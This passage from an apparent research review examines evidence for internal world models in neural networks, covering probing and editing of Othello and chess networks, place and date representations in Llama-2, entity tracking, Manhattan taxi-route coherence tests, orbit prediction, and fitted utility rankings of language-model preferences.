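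The network also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% by move 58, although its most likely move is nearly always legal. The paper also describes an earlier test of the version trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, that network could accept a next move after one opening and reject it after the other, which would not happen if it relied only on an accurate board.

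Other evidence favours a shared board. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board late in the game, where the shortcuts are most common, the predicted moves still changed as expected, with an average of only 0.112 errors. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Edits made with probes trained on ordinary Othello worked almost as well in this variant as edits made with probes trained on the variant itself. That would be surprising if the network had a separate set of rules for each game and no common representation.

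Local rules may be how the network computes the board. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot process one move per layer. It has to combine many partial clues in parallel. The result can still be a board that later layers use, as the edits show. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models generally combine cruder and more sophisticated mechanisms in this way.

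If a network assembles its representation of the board from local rules, that representation should be most likely to be wrong in unusual positions, where several rules fail together. These errors would barely lower average accuracy on ordinary games.

### Searching for positions where the rules fail

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for those positions. They call a chess network sound if its preferred move is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. One illegal move is enough to disprove soundness, so they built opponents that try to force one. The opponents play White and always move legally. The most effective one chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

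Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods, and tested each network against five ways of choosing White's moves. The test games started from 1,000 openings taken from each network's training data. On ordinary unseen games, networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but the tests showed that none of the 24 networks always made legal moves.

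One network, trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games, made an illegal move about once in 700 on ordinary games, but the strongest opponent made it fail in 97% of attempts. The opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5% of attempts, and in the rest of its successes the network declared the game over too early. Misjudging the end of a game is still an error, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network tracks where the pieces are.

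A similar network trained on 16 million human games looked much stronger, losing to the same opponent in just under 40% of attempts. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was steering games back towards familiar positions, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves. The opponent then succeeded in 67% of attempts after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. Human players rarely make most of the legal moves open to them, so their games give a network little evidence for distinguishing illegal moves from legal but bad ones.

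Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to predict moves and report the position of every piece at the same time. For the 10 million random games, this raised the accuracy of the board probe from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%, yet the strongest opponent still won about 97% of the time. In another test, White chose moves meant to cause errors in the board probe. When the network trained only to predict moves made an illegal move in reply, that move would have been legal on the probe's version of the board in only 14% of cases. In the other 86%, the network made the move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

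Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by their probes plays no causal role in most of their networks. This seems to conflict with the editing experiments, but Balogh and Jelasity's probes labelled pieces by absolute colour and read only the last layer, by which point a network needs to have turned its board into a choice of move. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at the sixth layer of the 8-layer network and did not reach similar accuracy until the twelfth layer of the 16-layer one. Balogh and Jelasity also relied on attacks and a comparison of gradients, whereas Li, Nanda and Karvonen changed the represented board directly and saw the predicted moves change with it. Those edits remain the better evidence that networks use the board. The attacks show that a network can represent the board accurately and still fail to apply the rules to it.

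### Why games are a favourable case

In a board game, the moves determine the position. A short program can compute it, so researchers know what a probe should find and which moves should become legal after they edit the model's representation of the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, uses chess for this reason. Language models learn about places and dates from text that determines the facts much less strictly.

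A mistake about the board also affects more of the predictions that follow than a mistake about most facts in ordinary text would. When training games consist of random legal moves, the best possible prediction spreads its probability over all the legal moves and no others. A network that gets the colour of one disc wrong will often get the set of legal moves wrong too, on that turn or a later one, and its loss will rise.

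Even in board games, training constrains a network only on the positions in its training data. Two chess networks can be equally accurate on ordinary games but behave differently after a strange opening, just as two objectives can earn the same reward in training but conflict elsewhere. In chess, though, the rules supply a correct answer for any new position, so developers can generate as many further examples as they like. When Balogh and Jelasity increased the number of random training games from 500,000 to 10 million, the success rate of an opponent making random legal moves fell from 95% to 67%. The strongest opponent still succeeded nearly every time, but the average length of its games rose from 21 moves to 52.

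## Places and dates in Llama-2, and the word-association test

A language model has no explicit rules for geography, and its training text rarely states coordinates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) nonetheless used probes to recover a map and a timeline from models' activations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) has since recovered a rougher version of the same map from word associations alone, without running a language model.

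### Reading a map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists. Three are lists of places, with about 40,000 around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. The other three give the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark fed each name or headline to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and saved every layer's activations at its last token. They then fitted a linear regression from activations to coordinates or dates, and tested it on items left out of the fit.

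The main measure was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91 on world places, 0.84 on years of death and 0.75 on headlines, but only 0.36 on New York, where most of the places are obscure. The smallest scored 0.88, 0.79, 0.56 and 0.22 on the same lists. Pythia, a family of smaller models trained on less text, did much worse. Accuracy rose through the first half of a model's layers and then levelled off. Using nonlinear probes or asking for the location in the prompt did little to improve accuracy.

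Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce a map that the model lacks. If the activations contained only a separate marker for each country, the probe could learn from its training examples to turn the marker for France into France's average latitude and longitude. It would then put every French town in the middle of France and score well, even if nothing in the model related France's position to Spain's.

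To test for this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. With the largest model, leaving the country out raised this share from 7% to 16%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot, which they took as weak evidence that the model represents more than country membership. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference.

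They also found single neurons that track place or time. The activation of one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding this neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted when completing a sentence about when a famous work was written. Setting a "space neuron" to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences about the continent's oldest cities or highest mountains.

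### The same test without a network

Barenholtz repeated the probing with static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of 300 numbers in every sentence, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the lists for the words in each name, without running the name through a network, then fitted the same kind of regression to Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures. Depending on the embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The published Llama-2 scores were 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

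The vectors contain geographic information because people use different words when they write about different regions. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western ones are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". Together, a place name's similarities to such words narrow down its longitude.

Much of Llama-2's advantage comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting every place to be at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting year of death from the true century alone gives 1.00, to two decimals. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of word vectors. Within centuries, neither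 correlation for year of death exceeded 0.12.

Averaged word vectors also cannot show which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, computed from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. The article vectors closed most of the gap in R² for names that had one.

| Vectors given to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
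|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On places, the article vectors match Pythia's R² but have about twice its median error. Because R² penalises large errors heavily, Pythia's predictions must usually be closer but sometimes very far off. The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each is already matched to the right person or place, and they come from Wikipedia, which Gurnee and Tegmark used to build the list of places. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can produce scores this high, not as a fair comparison with the network.

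The reanalysis also contains some evidence for a finer map. Barenholtz removed everything linearly predictable from a place's country from Llama-2's activations, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53, well above the original probe's correlations. After Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain information about position within a country that the first probe largely missed, and most of it is not linearly predictable from GloVe's vectors.

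Barenholtz's results show that a successful probe isn't enough to infer an internal map that goes beyond word associations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this kind of inference to concluding that a pond represents a word because someone could read the word from the ripples when block letters fall in. Barenholtz's results don't rule out such a map in Llama-2, and Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

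### Why word associations contain a map

A map made of word associations may still be a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how one could arise. Word embeddings approximately reproduce, for each pair of words, the quantity

log(P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))),

which measures how much more often words i and j appear together than they would by chance. For months, this depends mostly on the time between them: April appears with May more often than with October. Karkada and colleagues prove that if it depends only on that distance, the vectors for the twelve months form a closed loop. Years form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. Each component of a vector rises and falls like a wave as one moves through the year or across the map, and a linear probe can add several waves together to approximate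 a date or a latitude. They found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models.

They then deleted every count of two months appearing together from their Wikipedia statistics, which removed the most direct evidence of the months' order. The vectors still formed a circle with the months in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more with December, and "beach" with August. This is good evidence for one premise of the underdetermination thesis, that a fact about the world leaves traces throughout the text.

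The wave account may also explain a failure that Barenholtz found. When a whole continent was missing from a probe's training data, every method, including Llama-2, predicted coordinates there badly. With the Americas missing, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 153 degrees. A sum of waves that fits longitude well over Africa, Europe, Asia and Oceania need not continue in a straight line across the Atlantic. Llama-2 also predicted dates worse at the ends of the timeline. Its median error was 509 years when the earliest period was missing and 337 when the latest was, compared with 97 to 133 for periods in the middle. These failures are evidence against straight axes for longitude and time inside the model, but a curved map could also produce them.

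### Editing places and dates

Word vectors produce no output that an intervention could change, so Barenholtz's baseline cannot explain the effects of interventions such as editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Equivalent experiments on places and dates have had mixed success.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, asked GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which country a city is in. They used a probe to read the city's coordinates from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to push these coordinates away from the true ones, accuracy fell almost to zero, but pushing them closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The fall is weak evidence that the model uses these coordinates, because a large enough push can damage a network in many ways. A more specific edit moved the model's representation of Tokyo towards Buenos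 Aires. A country classifier trained on the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, though the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

Dates have been easier to edit than places. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 that predict the birth year the model will give for a person. Without edits, the model correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they added more of one direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Over 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated birth year averaged 0.84. The corresponding correlation for longitude was 0.55.

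The edits also changed answers to unrelated questions. Across the properties that Heinzerling and Inui tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property they meant to edit and 0.58 for the others. The directions may partly encode the size of numbers in general, though some overlap is reasonable because a person born later will usually die later. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Swapping a small part of the activations between prompts with different years changed the tense the model predicted next. In early layers, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time when the replacement came from a four-digit number that was not a date.

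These experiments show that models use some of the information that probes find, but not that a model uses a single map or timeline for every question about place or time.

### Pain, emotion and preferences

Researchers also probe for states much closer to preferences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported that activations in 25 models distinguish sentences about pain from matched controls. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character in a story feels. They asked for stories that did not use the name of the emotion or its direct synonyms.

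Barenholtz ran the same kinds of test with averaged word vectors. The vectors scored a sentence about pain higher than a control sentence 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models. The original emotion stories were not public, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication with 12 emotions. The vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of these stories, compared with about 8% for uniform guessing. Even without the word "desperate", a story makes the emotion fairly clear if the character has lost a job and a marriage and is about to be arrested.

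A probe for preferences faces the same problem. If it predicts that a model will choose "a village gets clean water" over "a village floods", it may be detecting the pleasant and unpleasant words in the descriptions. Researchers therefore need to show that the model's activations predict its choices better than a baseline such as word vectors or a separate text encoder. Some studies of preference probes make such a comparison.

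### Keeping track of objects in a story

We can test a model without relying on associations with names by checking whether it can follow events it has never read about. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a bookmark in a drawer and notices a key there, then moves the bookmark to a basket and the key to a bag. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations, in which Mia later takes the key either from the bag or from a box. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it is the same whether a key is moved from the bag to the box or from the box to the bag.

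Random guessing would score 50% on this test. Pythia's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People who chose between two answers after reading under time pressure scored 79%, which Pythia matched at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, made almost no errors even in stories with four objects and four locations. Replacing familiar objects with absurd ones, such as a volcano, or their names with invented words, such as "kel" for "key", changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

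However, a high score doesn't require keeping track of the room throughout the story. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, a reader could answer by finding the last move that involves the object and noting where it ended up.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models do something similar. They gave CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model trained heavily on computer code, descriptions of seven boxes followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. Each prompt ended by asking what one box contained. If the model had kept a full record, probes at the end of the prompt should have shown where every object was, but they were right less than 30% of the time for the objects mentioned in the prompt. Probes trained to detect only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly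 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The model seemed to collect the relevant facts once it reached the question.

This shortcut leads to predictable mistakes. CodeLlama marks a removed object as gone without tying the removal to a particular box. Tang and colleagues put a hat in Box 3, told the model to remove the hat from Box 0, and asked what was in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left out the hat 84% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so 49% of the time. When the instructions were to remove an object and then put it in another box, CodeLlama's error rate was 62% and Llama 3.1's was 1%.

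*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found similarly fragmented representations in spatial reasoning. Probes predicted positions with an R² of up to 0.40, and edits changed the answers, but different kinds of spatial tasks involved largely different features.

Othello-GPT could not rely on this kind of lookup, because its input never states who owns a square. A story usually names an object and its new location together, and Tang and colleagues suspect that, as a result, training doesn't push a model to keep a running record. Training on text may therefore fix a model's answers to common questions about a scene much more firmly than its representation of the whole scene.

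## New York taxi routes: accurate directions from an inaccurate map

A city's streets are a good test of whether a network has learned how a place is laid out or only the answers to common questions about it, because researchers can check every answer against the real map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give taxi directions in Manhattan. The directions were almost always valid, but taken together, the networks' answers did not fit any possible street plan.

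Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-east. The training data didn't include the map or the intersections along the way. One training set contained shortest routes, and a second contained shortest routes after random delays had slowed some streets, as traffic does. The third contained random walks, with the stopping point recorded as the destination.

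Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid on trips with new pairs of start and destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the current intersection from the networks' activations in at least 91% of cases.

### Two tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, concerns systems that move between a finite number of states according to fixed rules. It implies that a state is fully described by what can happen next, so two histories lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are possible after both.

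A simple example is a street with four corners, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, where a car drives one block at a time. Starting from corner 1, the routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at corner 2, so a network that has learned the street should allow the same onward routes after each. Corners 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart, because a car at either one can go east or west. Separating them takes a route of at least two blocks, such as "east, east", which is possible from corner 2 but runs off the end of the street from corner 3. A network that confused these corners could still give a valid next direction at both.

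Checking only the next move can miss severe errors. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into a Connect-4 grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the position and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are so rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes to different states and looks at the continuations that should be accepted after one route but not the other. Its precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the correct ones that are among the network's. Since a network gives every continuation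 some probability, they counted a continuation as accepted only if each direction in it had a probability above 1%.

The researchers ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, including the one whose internal representation of the board Li and colleagues had read and edited. The last column of the table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route or game when the researchers replaced about one move in ten with a random legal one.

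| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with random delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks through Manhattan | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

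A compression failure is a form of incoherence, like a cycle in a set of preferences. The network predicts that a turn is possible after one route to a corner and impossible after another, and no street map could make both predictions correct. Vafa and colleagues examined only one network per training set, so their results don't show whether a second training run would produce the same mistakes.

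A pair of routes fails the compression test if even one of 30 sampled continuations falls below the threshold after the second route, so the score depends heavily on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression score rose from about 0.5 to 0.79, while its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. That network may have learned the streets better than its score in the table suggests. The evidence against the other two taxi networks is firmer, because their distinction recall stayed at or below 0.34 at all four thresholds tested.

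### Detours and impossible streets

The detour experiment shows why these errors matter. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing half cut it to zero. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so this network's training data contained no examples of recovering from one.

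The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random turns replaced half of its own. It did worse when the replacement was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. When these turns replaced three quarters of its own, only 51% of its routes were valid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They generated routes for 6,400 trips and placed the intersections at their real locations. Their program added the real streets that the routes followed, and invented a street whenever the network took a turn that did not exist. It chose the invented street that kept the route valid for as long as possible. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

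A few random errors could also put false streets on a map. To check this, the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's map was. The trips, between randomly chosen intersections, were unusually hard, and only 65% to 80% of the three networks' routes were valid. But trips like those in training produced similar maps, so the choice of trips does not explain the false streets.

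### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues then tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. If two lists of clues allow the same arrangements, a model should treat the same further statements as valid after either list.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Among the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, the 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, at 0.53. The compression test is again strict, because a model fails if it judges any of five sampled statements differently after the two lists. If GPT-4's judgements were independent, its score of 0.21 would correspond to agreement on about 73% of individual statements, which is still poor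 for a model that solved all the complete puzzles.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network's knowledge might also be accurate for one task but fail to transfer to another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The network predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

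They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had worked out the orbits from this law, it should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each sample, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

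Vafa and colleagues found a clearer pattern in Othello. They took a network that already predicted legal moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, and that task never penalised it for confusing two boards with the same legal moves.

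To test this more generally, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled examples at a time. They checked whether the networks gave different labels to different boards. The network with the same basic design as Othello-GPT scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect, for boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves.

The network may still represent the rest of the board, since Nanda and colleagues used probes to recover nearly all of it from Othello-GPT. Learning to predict moves also helped with other tasks. After fine-tuning, the pre-trained network identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch. The labelling test measures which differences a network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples, and a probe may find others.

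### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The symbols didn't show that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbours, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the orbits. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity.

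Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make the networks more robust to their own errors. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

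The second result has a simple explanation. Over a short interval, a planet's next position is roughly where it would have gone in a straight line, plus a shift proportional to the force. A network given only two positions can extend the line through them, but must then calculate the shift. If it is given most of an orbit, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Fitting an ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise.

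Both representations accurately describe the same orbits, and a design choice determined which one the network learned. In a new situation, such as a planet passing a second star, the law of gravity would still apply but the ellipse would not. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they did not show that a network from which probes can read the force would apply Newton's law to a new task.

### Structures that models encode but do not use

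Language models can also learn a structure from their prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a list of the words visited on a random walk across it. As the list grew, the models' activations for words on neighbouring squares became more similar, mirroring the grid's layout.

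The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid and generally did worse on a five-by-five one. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some scored above 75% on the smaller grid. The models had encoded the grid and could often learn the rule, but they struggled to combine the two. When the same words reappeared in the examples, the models' activations reflected the grid less accurately than during the walk.

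The open models reliably named a possible next word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and only a few formatting symbols separated it from their answer. The grid was equally easy to detect in their activations in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better than the open ones when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they could not tell how many of the errors came from failing to encode the grid and how many from failing to use it.

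Later work suggests that a different prompt can partly fix the problem. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) began the prompt with up to 32 solved examples. Each example had its own random walk and assignment of words to squares, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose for nine models from seven families. It also rose when the examples used a differently shaped network of squares.

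Solved examples in the prompt made the models rely more on the grid, though they didn't make it easier to read from the activations. Matsutani and colleagues measured how much more the probability of the correct answer fell when they erased the grid from the activations than when they erased unrelated information. This difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. They caution that greater reliance on the grid explains only part of the improvement, since the models also learned shortcuts such as ruling out some of the candidate words. Still, a model can hold the same information under two prompts and use it much more under one of them, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the information is missing.

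### Whether more varied training closes the gaps

Training leaves a model's knowledge underdetermined, like its objective, wherever it does not penalise the difference between two candidates. For example, two different street maps might predict every training route equally well. Supporters of the underdetermination thesis can reply that larger and more varied training penalises more of these differences, since a map error that doesn't affect shortest routes will eventually affect a detour.

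The taxi experiment supports the part of this reply about variety. The network trained on routes with random delays had about 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and 14 times as much training data, but scored about the same on both tests. The network trained on random walks was no larger than the one trained with delays and had just under three times as much data, but its distinction recall was 1.00, compared with 0.24. Random walks visit corners in many more ways, including ways that no sensible driver would choose. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the amount of data also differed, but size alone clearly did not correct the map.

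Park (2026) tested the effect of task variety more directly in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, training small networks on questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as arbitrary codes. The questions covered seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Networks trained on a single task represented the cities in different ways, and their representations varied considerably even when only the random seed differed. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average similarity of about 0.85 out of 1 in their later layers, even when they had no task in common. The single-task networks also answered their questions accurately, so the greater similarity came from the variety of tasks rather than from better performance.

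Large language models have had far more varied training than any of these networks, but there is little direct evidence about them. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models had been trained on a great deal of text about gravity. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the problem as well as solve it. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

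Broader training is easier to provide for maps than for values. A developer can check any number of unusual routes against a street map, but when accuracy and approval conflict, the developer needs a judge who can recognise the accurate answer even when it is unwelcome.

Varied training also does not guarantee that a network will fit new facts into what it has already learned. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. It could use the cities in the other tasks after learning them through questions about angles, but only in distance questions after learning them through distances. Adding distance questions to another task gave worse results than training on that task alone, and probes then misplaced the new cities by nearly ten times as much as after training without distances. A network trained on the invented cities from the start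 placed them as accurately as any others.

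## Utility Engineering: one fitted ranking of 500 outcomes

Researchers check a model's choices against one another because there is no external reference for what its preferences should be. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 language models and 500 outcomes. It found that the more capable a model was, the better a single utility function predicted its choices, and concluded that value systems emerge in language models with scale.

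Utility Engineering shows that capable models choose between outcomes in an orderly way. But the order may be coarse, and more capable models may look more orderly partly because they answer more reliably.

### From forced choices to utilities

Each outcome is a short statement, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" or "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The researchers presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the world, labeled them A and B, and asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

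The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers fitted each model's utilities to 8,965 of them, or about 7%. They began by comparing each outcome with two others chosen at random. After a first fit, they kept adding pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They tested the fit on separate, randomly chosen pairs.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used the Thurstonian model, a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve. For outcome x, the curve has a mean μx, which measures how highly the language model values x on average, and a standard deviation σx, which measures how much that value varies. Each choice compares one draw from the curve for x with an independent draw from the curve for y, and the higher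 draw wins. The probability of choosing x is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)).

The numerator is the gap between the two average utilities, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the draws. The function Φ converts their ratio into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while a horse has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap between the means is 1, and √(0.36 + 0.64) is also 1, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If both standard deviations doubled, the probability would fall to 69%, although the kayak would still rank above the horse.

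A fitting program adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The main test is the share of held-out pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean.

### Trends with capability

Utility Engineering measures scale by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models scored between roughly 50% and 90%. The table shows how strongly each result correlated with MMLU accuracy.

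| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average confidence of choices | 0.87 |
| Rate of preference cycles (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Error in valuing gambles with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing gambles with implied probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing states as means to an end | −0.56 |
| Free-form answers that match the top-ranked option | 0.87 |

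For GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices. Its average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, was 90.3%. When Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on coin flips, accuracy was 50.3% and average confidence was 58.7%. Confidence was above 50% because 20 flips rarely split evenly.

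Later work has reproduced the basic result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, averaged 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so a model no longer needs to be especially large to make orderly choices.

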